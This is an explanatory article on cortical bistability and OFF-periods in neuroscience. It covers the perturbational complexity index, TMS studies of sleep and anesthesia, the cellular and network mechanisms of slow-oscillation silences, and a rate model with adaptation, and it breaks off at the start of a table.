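# Cortical bistability, OFF-periods and low perturbational complexity

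## Slow waves, silent periods and the perturbational complexity index

Cortical bistability is the tendency of neurons in the cerebral cortex to fall silent after a brief activation. It occurs in deep sleep, under many anesthetics and after some severe brain injuries. The silence, called an OFF-period, is a pause in the firing of a whole population of cortical neurons and typically lasts up to a few hundred milliseconds. The perturbational complexity index (PCI), which researchers use to study consciousness, measures the complexity of the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse. PCI is high in people who are awake or dreaming and low in people in dreamless sleep or under general anesthesia. The leading explanation for the low values is that an OFF-period ends the response before it can become complex.

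Neurophysiologists use "bistability" loosely here. In mathematics, it means that two stable states coexist under the same parameters. A cortex that falls silent after a stimulus is not necessarily bistable in that sense.

### The slow oscillation

The large, slow waves of sleep were visible in the first human electroencephalograms (EEGs, recordings of voltage from electrodes on the scalp), which Hans Berger published in 1929. In 1993, Mircea Steriade and colleagues published three papers on anesthetized cats that gave the first account of what single neurons do during these waves. According to the review *The Slow Oscillation in Cortical and Thalamic Networks*, they recorded the voltage inside individual neurons together with the EEG and found that most neurons alternated between two states. In what later authors named the up-state, a barrage of synaptic input depolarized the neuron, bringing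 its membrane voltage close enough to threshold for it to fire. In the down-state, the input subsided, the membrane became hyperpolarized (its voltage moved away from threshold) and firing stopped. The membrane voltage is 7–10 mV higher in the up-state than in the down-state, according to *Large Scale Cortical Functional Networks Associated with Slow-Wave and Spindle-Burst-Related Spontaneous Activity*. *The thalamic low-threshold Ca2+ potential* gives the frequency of the cycle as 0.2–0.9 Hz, or about once every one to five seconds.

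The cortex can produce this rhythm on its own. In Steriade's cats, the rhythm survived lesions of the thalamus, which exchanges signals with nearly all of the cortex, and cuts through the fibers that join the hemispheres. Other groups later recorded it in surgically isolated slabs of cortex and in cortical slices kept in a dish. In *Multiscale dynamical characterization of cortical brain states*, Sanchez-Vives, Manasanch and colleagues (2025) therefore call the slow oscillation the default activity of the cortical network, the pattern to which cortical circuits return under many different conditions. Some modelers have argued that the intact brain also needs oscillators in the thalamus to produce the rhythm, and Sanchez-Vives and colleagues acknowledge that the thalamus affects the timing and spread of the waves.

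Down-state, OFF-period and slow wave are names for the same event recorded in different places. An electrode inside a neuron records the down-state, in which the membrane is hyperpolarized. Electrodes placed among many neurons record the OFF-period, a gap in the population's firing. An electrode on the scalp or the cortical surface records the slow wave, a deflection below 4 Hz that is large because many neurons enter and leave the down-state nearly together. In human sleep, these waves usually travel from the front of the brain towards the back.

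Many authors use the terms interchangeably, but inferring one from another becomes less reliable the farther the recording is from the neuron. A scalp electrode sums the voltages of a large patch of cortex and does not record the spikes of individual neurons, so a slow wave alone is not enough to show that cortical neurons have gone quiet. Nor is it enough to show that someone is unconscious. *Consciousness and complexity* (Sarasso, Casali and colleagues, 2021) reports that large, persistent slow waves can occur in conscious people who have taken the drugs atropine or tiagabine, in some cases of prolonged epileptic seizure, and in rare cases of children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder.

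### Magnetic pulses in wakefulness and sleep

Early in the night, non-rapid eye movement (NREM) sleep reaches its deepest stage and slow waves dominate the EEG. People woken at this point often give a very short report of what was on their mind, or none. Massimini, Tononi and Huber (2009) point out in *Slow waves, synaptic plasticity and information processing* that healthy adults deny having had any experience only when they wake from this early NREM sleep.

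Marcello Massimini and colleagues stimulated the cortex directly to find out what had changed in it. In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a coil held against the head emits a brief magnetic pulse, which induces an electric field in the cortex below and makes neurons there fire. A cap of EEG electrodes (60 in these experiments) records the response. The response to a single pulse is small compared with the brain's ongoing activity, so experimenters repeat the pulse, often a few hundred times, and average the recordings. They also mask the noise of the coil so that the sleeper does not hear it. The method bypasses the sense organs and the thalamus, and the subject does not have to perform a task.

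Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory also motivated the experiments. It holds that a system is conscious to the extent that it has a large repertoire of states (information) and cannot be split into independent parts (integration). If the theory is right, a direct pulse to the cortex in dreamless sleep should produce activity that either stays near the coil, indicating lost integration, or spreads everywhere in the same form, indicating lost information.

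In *Breakdown of cortical effective connectivity during sleep* (2005), Massimini and colleagues applied TMS to the premotor cortex. During quiet wakefulness, a first response appeared under the coil after about 15 milliseconds, followed by a sequence of waves that moved to connected areas several centimeters away, some in the other hemisphere. When they repeated the stimulation during deep NREM sleep, the first response was stronger, but it died out quickly and did not leave the stimulated area.

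A local response could simply mean that the pulse was too weak for a sleeping brain. Massimini, Ferrarelli and colleagues (2007), in *Triggering sleep slow waves by transcranial magnetic stimulation*, tested this by varying the intensity and site of the pulses. Over the sensorimotor cortex, pulses above 130% of motor threshold (the lowest intensity that produces a muscle twitch) set off a single slow wave that started under the coil and spread outward across most of the cortex. Its shape matched that of the sleeper's spontaneous slow waves. With suitable settings, every pulse triggered a slow wave at any depth of NREM sleep, and a train of pulses roughly doubled slow-wave activity over the whole scalp. In wakefulness, the same strong pulses produced a pattern of activity that differed from place to place and changed from moment to moment, with no slow wave.

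A strong enough pulse makes the sleeping cortex respond almost everywhere, so how far the response spreads is not enough to distinguish sleep from waking. But no pulse intensity tested made different areas of the sleeping cortex respond differently and in sequence.

### The index and its validation

PCI quantifies this visual difference. Casali and colleagues (2013) introduced it in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*. They start from the averaged EEG response over the first 300 milliseconds and use the scalp voltages to estimate the currents at thousands of points on the cortex. A statistical test then marks each point at each moment as significantly active (1) or not (0), which gives a grid with one row per point and one column per time step. PCI measures how hard this grid is to compress, normalized for the overall share of ones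 and zeros.

A compression program, like the one that makes a zip file, saves space by exploiting repetition. A local response compresses well because it leaves most of the grid at zero. A uniform wave fills the grid but also compresses well, because the rows are nearly identical. Only a response that reaches many areas and takes a different course in each is hard to compress. One of Casali's volunteers showed all three kinds of response. In wakefulness, a pulse with a field of 90 V/m at the cortex gave a PCI of 0.51. In NREM sleep, 90 V/m produced a local response with a PCI of 0.21, and 160 V/m produced a global slow wave with a PCI of 0.23.

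The full data set held 208 recordings from 52 people, 32 of them healthy and 20 with brain injuries. The ranges were as follows.

| Condition | People | PCI range |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| NREM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Midazolam, deep sedation | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Propofol anesthesia | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Xenon anesthesia | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Unresponsive wakefulness syndrome | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
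| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Emerged from minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

Patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome (UWS, formerly called the vegetative state) open their eyes but show no behavioral sign of consciousness. Minimally conscious patients show some behavior that goes beyond reflexes, and patients who have emerged from that state can communicate again. The two locked-in patients were fully aware but could communicate reliably only by moving their eyes up and down.

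No healthy person's waking PCI overlapped with any value from sleep or anesthesia, and neither the site nor the strength of the pulse had a significant effect on PCI in wakefulness. The three drugs act by different mechanisms but all lowered PCI to about the same level, which supports the index because it makes a peculiarity of one drug an unlikely cause. Lighter propofol sedation, in which subjects still responded to a loud voice or a mild shake, gave intermediate values (0.34–0.42). Casali and colleagues also found that PCI grew similarly in all conditions just after the pulse. From about 100 milliseconds on, it kept rising in wakefulness but levelled off in the unconscious conditions, as one would expect if something had stopped the response partway.

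The 2013 study described itself as hypothesis-generating, though. Its patient groups were small, and its evidence on dreaming came from one sleeper, who had a PCI of 0.46 in rapid eye movement (REM) sleep and reported a dream on waking.

Three years later, Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) reported a larger test in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*. They first assembled a benchmark group of 150 people, healthy or brain-injured, who could all say whether they had been conscious. The group covered ordinary wakefulness, unconsciousness, and "disconnected" consciousness, in which a person has experiences but does not respond to the surroundings, as in dreams. A cutoff of 0.31 separated the conscious conditions from the unconscious ones without error.

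The perfect score is limited evidence of the cutoff's accuracy, because the researchers chose the cutoff using the same people it then classified. Patients who were not used to choose it provided a better test. The cutoff classified 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients (94.7%) as conscious. Of 43 UWS patients, 9 had values in the range of conscious people. Casarotto and colleagues suggest that these nine may have kept a capacity for consciousness that their behavior did not reveal. The patients could not report whether they were conscious, so the data cannot settle whether the index was right about them.

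Sarasso and colleagues explain that researchers in this field count a person as conscious if there is a report at the time, a report afterwards or a reliable behavioral sign, and as unconscious if all of these are missing. A sleeper who had an experience but forgot it before waking would be wrongly counted as unconscious. PCI has been checked against reports, which are the best evidence available, so any errors in the reports also affect PCI.

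### Why a simple response is puzzling

PCI is low in slow-wave sleep even though the cortex remains anatomically connected and active. The fibers between areas are the same as they were a few minutes earlier, when the subject was awake. Massimini, Tononi and Huber cite recordings in which average cortical firing rates during slow-wave sleep resemble those of quiet wakefulness.

The sleeping cortex also reacts to input. *State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain* (Destexhe, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) reviews recordings in which music played to sleeping patients evoked high-frequency activity in the auditory cortex much like the waking response. Sleep weakened mainly the late part of the response, beyond the first auditory areas. When Steriade's group injected current into single neurons of cats, the neurons fired a similar number of spikes in slow-wave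 sleep and in wakefulness, according to the same review. In the 2005 TMS study, the initial response during sleep was, if anything, larger than in wakefulness.

The failure therefore comes after the first reaction. Massimini, Tononi and Huber tentatively proposed an explanation in 2009: during NREM sleep, any local burst of activity, whether spontaneous or caused by TMS, sooner or later triggers a down-state, which prevents the activity from travelling further. On this account, a weak pulse produces a local wave and a strong pulse a global one, but both responses end in silence. They also mentioned a local increase in inhibition as an alternative. The TMS data of 2005 and 2007 could not settle the question because they were scalp voltages, which reveal slow waves but not the firing of neurons. Testing the idea requires detecting the silence itself and establishing when the effect of the pulse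 ends.

### Measuring silence and the loss of timing

Researchers infer that neurons have fallen silent when a slow wave coincides with a drop in signal power above 20 Hz, relative to the period before the stimulus. Firing neurons and the synaptic currents that go with them contribute to the fast components of the EEG and of the local field potential (the voltage that an electrode inside the brain picks up from the surrounding tissue), so these components shrink when a population stops firing.

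Rosanova, Fecchio and colleagues (2018), in *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain*, describe a typical procedure for detecting OFF-periods with EEG. They split each trial into frequencies between 8 and 45 Hz and compare the power at each moment with a baseline from 350 to 100 milliseconds before the pulse. They set changes that do not differ significantly from the baseline to zero. They then average what remains above 20 Hz, add it up between 100 and 350 milliseconds after the pulse, and take the mean over the four electrodes nearest the coil. They count a clearly negative result, together with a slow wave, as an OFF-period. The measure is indirect, since a partial drop in power does not show how many neurons stopped firing. Scalp muscles also generate fast activity, which the researchers have to remove before the analysis.

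The phase-locking factor (PLF) answers the question of timing. At any moment an oscillating signal has a phase, its position in the cycle between one peak and the next, which one can draw as an arrow of length 1 pointing in some direction on a circle. If the pulse controls the activity, the signal will be at about the same point of its cycle at, say, 80 milliseconds after every pulse, and the arrows from all trials will point the same way. If the pulse no longer has any influence, the arrows will point in all directions. PLF is the length of the average arrow. For $N$ trials with phases $\varphi_1(t),\dots,\varphi_N(t)$ at time $t$,

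$$\mathrm{PLF}(t)=\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{i\varphi_k(t)}\right|.$$

The result is 1 when all the phases are identical. It is about 0.71 when half of the arrows point at a right angle to the other half, and 0 when the two halves point in opposite directions.

Random phases still give a PLF above 0, because a finite number of random arrows never quite cancels out. A walk of $N$ steps in random directions ends roughly $\sqrt{N}$ steps from its start, so the average arrow has a length of roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$. For large $N$, the mean PLF is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\pi/N}$, which is about 0.16 for 30 trials and 0.06 for 200. A PLF of 0.16 can therefore be chance with 30 trials but a real effect with 200. Rosanova and colleagues therefore compare each value with the distribution of PLF before the pulse and keep only values that chance would exceed less than 1% of the time. For random phases,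 that threshold is about 0.39 with 30 trials and 0.15 with 200. The last moment PLF exceeds the threshold marks the end of the pulse's detectable influence on the timing of activity at that site.

Rosanova's group removes everything below 8 Hz before calculating PLF. Without this filter, the evoked slow wave, which follows each pulse at a similar delay, would keep PLF high even while the neurons underneath were silent. PLF does not depend on the size of the response, but when a signal becomes very small, noise determines its measured phase. PLF can therefore fall because the pulse no longer controls the timing of ongoing activity, or because there is hardly any activity left to measure. Both could be true during an OFF-period, and telling them apart requires examining the activity that resumes after the silence. If the pulse still controlled the timing of that activity, PLF would rise again.

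## Why cortical neurons fall silent after a burst of firing

Researchers usually attribute OFF-periods to adaptation, a form of negative feedback that builds up as neurons fire and then reduces their firing. Each spike lets sodium and calcium ions into a neuron, and these ions open potassium channels. Potassium then flows out, which hyperpolarizes the neuron and makes it harder to excite. The waking cortex adapts too, but acetylcholine and norepinephrine, which are plentiful in the waking brain, keep the potassium currents weak. Inhibitory neurons, depleted synapses and a loss of incoming excitation can also silence the cortex, and researchers still disagree about how much each contributes.

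### From firing to silence and back

Much of the evidence comes from slices of ferret cortex. Slices are normally quiet in a dish, but in 2000 Maria Sanchez-Vives and David McCormick found that they produce a slow oscillation of about 0.3 Hz when bathed in a fluid closer to that of the living brain. According to *The Slow Oscillation in Cortical and Thalamic Networks*, the researchers lowered magnesium from 2 to 1 millimolar and calcium from 2 to 1.2, and raised potassium from 2.5 to 3.5, which made the neurons more excitable. Whatever starts and stops the firing must therefore lie within the slice.

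Compte, Sanchez-Vives and colleagues (2003), in *Cellular and Network Mechanisms of Slow Oscillatory Activity*, built a computer model of such a slice to work out the steps. It has 1,024 pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, and 256 inhibitory interneurons, arranged along a 5 mm line. Each neuron contacts about 20 others, most of them nearby. The neurons differ slightly at random, and the most excitable ones fire occasionally without any input. Real slices also contain such neurons. When the experimenters blocked excitatory transmission, the slow oscillation stopped, but neurons at 4 of 10 recording sites in layer 5, a deep cortical layer, still fired occasionally.

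A cycle starts when several of these spontaneously active neurons happen to fire close together. They excite their neighbors, which excite others and send excitation back. Soon all the nearby neurons are firing, and the activity travels along the slice as a wave.

This recurrent excitation sustains the up-state, and inhibition keeps the activity from growing uncontrollably. Pyramidal cells in the model reach about 10 spikes per second and interneurons about 20. A pyramidal cell's inhibitory conductance is about four times its excitatory conductance, but each unit of inhibitory conductance carries less current. At a membrane voltage of −55 mV, the driving force is 55 mV for excitation and only 15 mV for inhibition. The opposing currents (1 × 55 against 4 × 15) nearly cancel, which keeps the firing rate moderate.

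Meanwhile, sodium accumulates in the pyramidal cells because spikes bring it in faster than a pump in the membrane can remove it. Sodium opens one type of potassium channel and calcium opens another. The outflow of potassium lowers the membrane voltage, so each neuron needs more excitation to fire. That excitation comes from other neurons undergoing the same change, so as they fire less, each neuron also receives less input. Eventually the network can no longer sustain its activity, which collapses abruptly even though the potassium currents grow gradually.

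During the silence that follows, no spikes bring sodium into the neurons, so the pump can remove the excess. The potassium currents decay and the neurons recover their excitability. When they fire again depends partly on chance, because the next wave starts only when spontaneously active cells happen to fire together again. Sanchez-Vives and colleagues describe recordings consistent with this explanation, in which silent periods begin with a highly synchronized, predictable phase and then become more random.

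The model also reproduces how slices react to a stimulus. A brief current into 50 neurons starts a wave like the spontaneous ones, but not immediately after another wave, when the potassium currents are still strong. Real slices are also unresponsive just after an up-state. However, their silences last 2–4 seconds, roughly ten times as long as a typical OFF-period in a sleeping person, so slices are a better guide to the order of events than to their timing.

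### Tests of the potassium currents

One way to test the explanation is to inject current into a single neuron so that it fires while the rest of the network stays quiet. Any hyperpolarization that follows must then come from the neuron itself. Sanchez-Vives, Nowak and McCormick (2000), in *Cellular Mechanisms of Long-Lasting Adaptation in Visual Cortical Neurons In Vitro*, injected current for 20 seconds at a time. The neurons gradually fired less, with time constants of 1–10 seconds, and a slow hyperpolarization followed. In similar experiments on 99 neurons, Descalzo, Gallego and Sanchez-Vives (2014), in *Adaptation in the Visual Cortex*, used a current that rose and fell rhythmically. It left the neurons hyperpolarized by 8.5 mV on average, which lasted about 33 seconds.

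A neuron's own firing can therefore hyperpolarize it by about as much as the difference between an up-state and a down-state. But the stimuli in these experiments imitated prolonged viewing of an image, whereas a magnetic pulse triggers a burst lasting a fraction of a second. The experiments do not show that the same currents would grow fast enough to end such a short burst.

Blocking a potassium current in an active network is a more direct test. *M-current modulation of cortical slow oscillations* reports such an experiment on ten ferret slices. The M-current flows through potassium channels that open slowly when a neuron is depolarized. Before treatment, up-states lasted 0.5 seconds on average and down-states 2.4 seconds. Blocking the M-current with the drug XE991 made the population fire more and lengthened its up-states. At least one potassium current therefore helps end the firing.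 The evidence for the sodium-dependent current in Compte's model is less direct, because Compte and colleagues inferred its role from the slow time course of the hyperpolarization and then showed that it was sufficient in the model.

Recordings from anesthetized cats seemed to contradict the potassium explanation. In 1996, Diego Contreras and colleagues measured the input resistance of neurons, which falls when channels open and rises when they close. Resistance rose over the course of an up-state, though it should have fallen if potassium channels were opening. They concluded that weakening synapses were a more likely cause of the silence.

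Compte and colleagues showed that the two observations are compatible. In their model, synaptic channels contribute far more to a neuron's total conductance than the adaptation currents do. When the potassium currents reduce firing, less input arrives and many synaptic channels close, so resistance rises even though some potassium channels have opened. Resistance would therefore rise under either explanation.

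If adaptation ended each up-state, firing should decline during the up-state, and up-states should have similar lengths. Jercog, Roxin and colleagues (2017), in *UP-DOWN cortical dynamics reflect state transitions in a bistable network*, found neither in recordings from the cortex of seven rats under urethane anesthesia. The population fired at almost the same rate at the end of an up-state as at its beginning. Up-states lasted 0.43 seconds on average and silent periods 0.46 seconds, but within each animal the standard deviation was about 70% of the mean.

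Jercog and colleagues concluded that random fluctuations in the network's input trigger the switches between activity and silence. They still found signs of adaptation: long active periods tended to be next to long silent ones, although the correlations were weak (about 0.2). Adaptation would explain this, because a fluctuation that ends the firing early leaves the neurons with little to recover from. Their model also explains why firing stays level during active periods. Adaptation in the excitatory cells lowers the firing of the inhibitory cells they drive, and the reduced inhibition compensates for most of the lost excitability. The model therefore predicted a marked decline in inhibitory firing during active periods, which the researchers confirmed in their recordings.

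In these rats, then, adaptation may have made the active state easier to disrupt without itself ending it. Adaptation may play a larger role in a slice, which receives no input from the rest of the brain.

### Acetylcholine and norepinephrine

During waking, neurons in the brainstem and at the base of the forebrain release acetylcholine and norepinephrine throughout the cortex. These neuromodulators change how neurons respond to other input. They bind to receptors that trigger signals inside the cell, which close potassium channels, including those that hyperpolarize the neuron after it fires. A neuron with fewer open potassium channels rests closer to its firing threshold and adapts less once it fires.

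When a person enters NREM sleep, the release of both substances drops and the potassium channels become more available. The same burst of firing then produces a stronger hyperpolarizing current. This would explain how a cortex with unchanged wiring can sustain its activity in wakefulness and fall silent a few minutes later.

*Model of Thalamocortical Slow-Wave Sleep Oscillations and Transitions to Activated States* (Bazhenov, Timofeev and colleagues, 2002) reports that in unanesthetized cats, down-states occur in slow-wave sleep but not in wakefulness or REM sleep. In REM sleep, acetylcholine is high again while the neurons that release norepinephrine are almost inactive. High acetylcholine may therefore be enough to prevent down-states, though slow-wave and REM sleep differ in other ways too.

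In Compte's model, potassium currents strongly affect the network's activity. Weakening only the sodium-dependent potassium current lengthened the up-states and shortened the down-states. Weakening it further made the neurons fire continuously, with no waves. The network was even more sensitive to the leak of potassium through channels that are always open. Increasing this leak by 3% produced short up-states and long down-states, while reducing it by 2% left the network active most of the time, with occasional brief silences. A modest drop in neuromodulation could therefore have a large effect, at least in a network already close to the boundary between these patterns of activity.

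In *Bistability, Causality, and Complexity in Cortical Networks*, D'Andola, Rebollo and colleagues (2017) changed the neuromodulation of ferret slices with a slow oscillation by adding norepinephrine and carbachol, a drug that imitates acetylcholine. The mixture increased firing and reduced the tendency to fall silent, so they call the resulting state "awake-like". They attribute most of the effect to blocked potassium channels, but the two substances have other effects too. Acetylcholine, for example, weakens transmission at excitatory synapses. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that neuromodulators control the silence, but weaker evidence that they do so through potassium channels alone.

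### Active inhibition

Interneurons could silence their neighbors directly by releasing the transmitter GABA. GABA-A receptors open chloride channels within milliseconds, and the effect of a single release fades within tens of milliseconds. GABA-B receptors open potassium channels through signals inside the cell, and their effects last hundreds of milliseconds, about as long as an OFF-period. Potassium current can therefore silence a neuron that has hardly fired, if the interneurons around it have fired.

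Sanchez-Vives and colleagues conclude from slice experiments and models that activating GABA-B receptors lengthens down-states and makes the switch into them sharper. When experimenters used drugs to block GABA-A receptors, the slices produced more intense bursts that travelled about eight times as fast, and in Compte's model the intervals between bursts also became longer. Fast inhibition is therefore not necessary for silence. Longer intervals are expected if adaptation causes the silence, because a more intense burst lets more sodium and calcium into the neurons. However, activity in a slice without GABA-A inhibition is close to an epileptic seizure, so the result does not exclude a role for fast inhibition in normal sleep.

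Researchers also want to know which interneurons contribute to the silence. Two large classes are candidates. Many cells that contain the protein parvalbumin inhibit the bodies of pyramidal cells, while cells that contain the peptide somatostatin mainly inhibit their dendrites. In genetically modified mice, experimenters can activate or silence one class at a time with light or drugs. Rosanova and colleagues, citing animal studies, attribute OFF-periods to stronger potassium currents "and/or" increased inhibition.

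Ending an up-state by activating interneurons shows that inhibition can cause silence, but not that it normally does. Almost any network would stop firing if enough of its inhibitory cells fired at once. Silencing the interneurons and measuring whether up-states last longer is a better test of their normal role. But interneurons also restrain firing during an up-state, so without them pyramidal cells fire more, adapt more and may fall silent because of that adaptation.

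### Synaptic depression

A synapse that transmits many spikes in quick succession can run low on transmitter, so each further spike has a weaker effect. If this happened at most of a network's excitatory synapses, recurrent excitation would fail even if the neurons themselves had not adapted. Contreras's group preferred this explanation, and Sanchez-Vives and colleagues name the model of Bazhenov and colleagues as a source of the proposal.

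Some of the evidence comes from experiments in 2000 on slabs of cortex isolated from the surrounding tissue in anesthetized cats. Between bursts of activity, neurons in a slab received only miniature potentials, which are depolarizations of about half a millivolt that occur when a synapse releases transmitter without a spike. These potentials were less frequent than usual for 1–2 seconds after each burst and then gradually recovered, so something in the synapses had changed. But because miniature potentials occur without spikes, their frequency is only an indirect sign of how well a synapse would transmit a spike.

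Synaptic depression is also hard to manipulate on its own, because a drug that changes transmitter release usually changes the first response as well as the later ones. Researchers have therefore relied on models. *Synaptic depression and slow oscillatory activity in a biophysical network model* describes a network with depressing excitatory synapses. The network was silent when the potassium concentration outside the cells was about 2.9 millimolar, oscillated slowly at 3.5 and oscillated more intensely at 4.2. In that model, the general excitability of the neurons matters at least as much as depression in determining whether the network is silent or active.

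### Lost input and the thalamus

Cortical neurons in the living brain constantly receive excitation from other areas and from the thalamus. The cat slabs, each about 10 by 6 mm, kept their blood supply but had no neural connections to the rest of the brain. Their neurons had a mean membrane voltage of about −70 mV, compared with −62 mV in intact cortex. The slabs were silent most of the time, but in 23 of 29 experiments they produced bursts that lasted 1.5 seconds on average and occurred two to six times a minute, while the adjacent intact cortex maintained its regular slow oscillation.

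The researchers suggested that a burst starts when enough miniature potentials coincide in one neuron to make it fire. A larger piece of cortex has more neurons in which this can happen, so it should be active more often. They confirmed this by isolating a whole gyrus (a fold of the cortex) of about 30 by 20 mm, which oscillated almost as often and as regularly as intact cortex.

Losing input makes neurons more hyperpolarized and prolongs their silence, which is one reason to expect OFF-periods near brain lesions. But it cannot explain why each burst in a slab ends, because the slab lacks outside input during the bursts as well as between them. Some process within the slab must stop the firing.

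Neurons can also lose input for a shorter time. When part of a network falls silent, the neurons it normally excites lose some excitatory input and may fall silent too. Physiologists call this loss of input disfacilitation. It can spread and deepen a silence that began for another reason.

The thalamus could cause disfacilitation across large parts of the cortex. In wakefulness, its neurons are fairly depolarized and pass on their input as a steady series of single spikes. When acetylcholine and norepinephrine fall in sleep, the thalamic neurons become hyperpolarized, which makes a class of calcium channels ready to open. The next excitation then triggers a short, rapid burst of spikes followed by a pause, so the cortex no longer receives steady input from the thalamus.

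Jercog and colleagues review experiments in which stimulating the thalamus started cortical up-states and suppressing it altered the cycle of up- and down-states. The thalamus's role in terminating up-states is less certain, because the effects of losing thalamic input are hard to separate from other simultaneous changes in the cortex. Cortical slices and slabs fall silent without a thalamus, so thalamic bursting cannot be a necessary cause of the silence.

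### Several causes after a single pulse

A magnetic or electrical pulse makes many neurons fire within a few milliseconds, which is more synchronous than most natural activity. The spikes let sodium and calcium into the neurons, use up transmitter at their synapses and excite nearby interneurons. Some also travel to the thalamus, where they can trigger a burst and a pause. All these effects reduce firing soon after the volley. Once the first neurons stop, the others receive less excitatory input (disfacilitation).

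This overlap makes the causes hard to rank. If blocking one potassium current only lengthens the up-state, the remaining currents or the interneurons may have ended it instead. The causes also affect one another, since stronger inhibition, for example, reduces firing, which limits adaptation. The 2021 review *Mutual Interactions between Brain States and Alzheimer’s Disease Pathology* describes how up-states end as not yet fully determined.

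Rosanova and colleagues found that high-frequency power in sleeping volunteers fell significantly below baseline about 127 milliseconds after the pulse. The effect of a single release of GABA on GABA-A receptors would mostly have faded by then, so the delay better fits slower processes, such as GABA-B inhibition and the potassium currents that follow firing. However, interneurons that kept firing could prolong fast inhibition. EEG cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because high-frequency suppression looks the same whichever process has stopped the neurons.

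## The dynamical regimes behind evoked silence

Adaptation can cause OFF-periods in several dynamical regimes, or patterns of network activity. When adaptation is strong, the cortical network alternates between firing and silence without any outside cause. When it is weaker, the network fires steadily until a pulse or a random fluctuation interrupts it.

### Two meanings of bistability

Theorists model a network by tracking a few quantities over time, such as its average firing rate and level of adaptation. At an equilibrium, these quantities stop changing. The equilibrium is stable if the network returns to it after a small disturbance. A network with two stable equilibria is bistable in the mathematical sense, like a light switch that stays up or down until someone pushes it.

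A system can also alternate between two conditions without being bistable. A beating heart contracts and relaxes, but neither condition is stable, because each leads to the other. Mathematicians call such a self-sustaining rhythm a limit cycle, a closed loop of values that the system repeatedly passes through. A limit cycle is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance.

Cattani, Galluzzi and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptation Shapes Local Cortical Reactivity*, distinguish the two meanings with a model of a small piece of cortex. They mapped its behavior across adaptation strengths and excitation levels. The model has a stable limit cycle in the region that they identify with what neurophysiologists call "cortical bistability". Two stable equilibria, one with high and one with low firing, coexist in a different region, which they did not study further.

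The neurophysiologists' term, bistability, still has some basis. Levenstein, Buzsáki and Rinzel (2019), in *NREM sleep in the rodent neocortex and hippocampus reflects excitable dynamics*, held adaptation constant in a similar model and found that the network had two stable states, one active and one silent. When adaptation is free to change and strong enough, firing raises it until the active state disappears, and silence lowers it until the silent state disappears. The network therefore jumps between two states that would each be stable if adaptation were constant. Sanchez-Vives and colleagues call this pattern of fast jumps and slow drifts a relaxation oscillation.

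The borders between regimes are bifurcations, parameter values at which equilibria or cycles appear, disappear or change their stability. In a saddle-node bifurcation, a stable and an unstable equilibrium merge and vanish. In a Hopf bifurcation, an equilibrium loses its stability and the system starts to oscillate. The oscillation can start small and grow as the parameter changes, or it can be large from the start. In the model of Cattani and colleagues, many of the Hopf bifurcations produce large oscillations from the start, so a small increase in adaptation can turn steady firing into a full alternation between firing and silence.

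### A model with fatigue

The model has three equations, one each for excitation, inhibition and fatigue:

$$\tau_E\frac{d\nu_E}{dt}=-\nu_E+\Phi_E(\mu_E,\sigma_E)$$

$$\tau_I\frac{d\nu_I}{dt}=-\nu_I+\Phi_I(\mu_I,\sigma_I)$$

$$\frac{da}{dt}=-\frac{a}{\tau_a}+\nu_E$$

Here $\nu_E$ and $\nu_I$ are the average firing rates of the excitatory and inhibitory neurons. The function $\Phi$ gives the rate at which the neurons would eventually fire if their input stayed the same, and it depends on the input's mean, $\mu$, and the size of its random fluctuations, $\sigma$. Each firing rate moves towards the value of $\Phi$ and gets most of the way there within 20 milliseconds for excitatory neurons ($\tau_E$) and 10 milliseconds for inhibitory ones ($\tau_I$).

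The variable $a$ is the fatigue of the excitatory neurons. Their firing adds to it, and without firing it decays with a time constant $\tau_a$ of 150 milliseconds, which means that about 37% is left after that time. Fatigue reduces firing by lowering the mean input to the excitatory neurons:

$$\mu_E=c_{EE}N_EJ_{EE}\,\nu_E+c_{EI}N_IJ_{EI}\,\nu_I+C_{\mathrm{ext}}J_{\mathrm{ext}}\,\nu_{\mathrm{ext}}-g_a a$$

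The first term is the excitation that excitatory neurons receive from one another, where $N_E$ is their number, $c_{EE}$ is the probability that one connects to another, and $J_{EE}$ is the change in voltage that each spike causes. In the model, each excitatory neuron receives input from about 38 others, and each of their spikes raises its voltage by 1.9 mV. The second term is negative and represents inhibition from about 129 inhibitory neurons, whose spikes each lower the voltage by 1.1 mV. The third term is excitation from outside the network, which grows with the number of external sources, $C_{\mathrm{ext}}$.

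In the last term, the adaptation strength $g_a$ determines how much a given amount of fatigue reduces the input. If the neurons fire steadily at 20 spikes per second, $a$ settles at 20 × 0.15 = 3. With an adaptation strength of 40 mV/s and a membrane time constant of 20 milliseconds, this lowers the average voltage by 3 × 40 × 0.02 = 2.4 mV. At 90 mV/s, the same firing would lower it by 5.4 mV, more than the 5 mV between a neuron's threshold and the voltage it resets to after a spike. The inhibitory neurons do not adapt.

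The third equation also gives a rough estimate of how long a silence lasts. When firing stops, nothing is added to $a$. If firing stops at a fatigue level $a_0$ and can restart once fatigue has fallen to $a_1$, the silence lasts

$$T=\tau_a\ln\frac{a_0}{a_1}.$$

Fatigue with a time constant of 150 milliseconds halves in 104 milliseconds and falls to a tenth in 345 milliseconds. The resulting silences therefore last about as long as OFF-periods, unless firing can restart at a fatigue level very close to the one at which it stopped.

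The equations describe an infinitely large population, in which the random differences between neurons average out. Cattani and colleagues also simulated a finite network of 6,300 excitatory and 2,580 inhibitory spiking neurons, whose average firing rate fluctuates randomly. These fluctuations blur the borders between the regimes, so a network close to a border occasionally falls silent even if it should fire steadily according to the equations.

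### From waking to burst suppression

The researchers kept the excitation constant and raised the adaptation strength in five steps. At each step, they looked for OFF-periods in 50 windows of 2 seconds without a stimulus and 50 windows after one. They counted an OFF-period when the network's firing rate fell below 5 Hz. The stimulus was a 2-millisecond burst of extra input to the excitatory neurons.

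| Case | Adaptation strength | OFF-periods without a stimulus | OFF-periods after a stimulus | Similar to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
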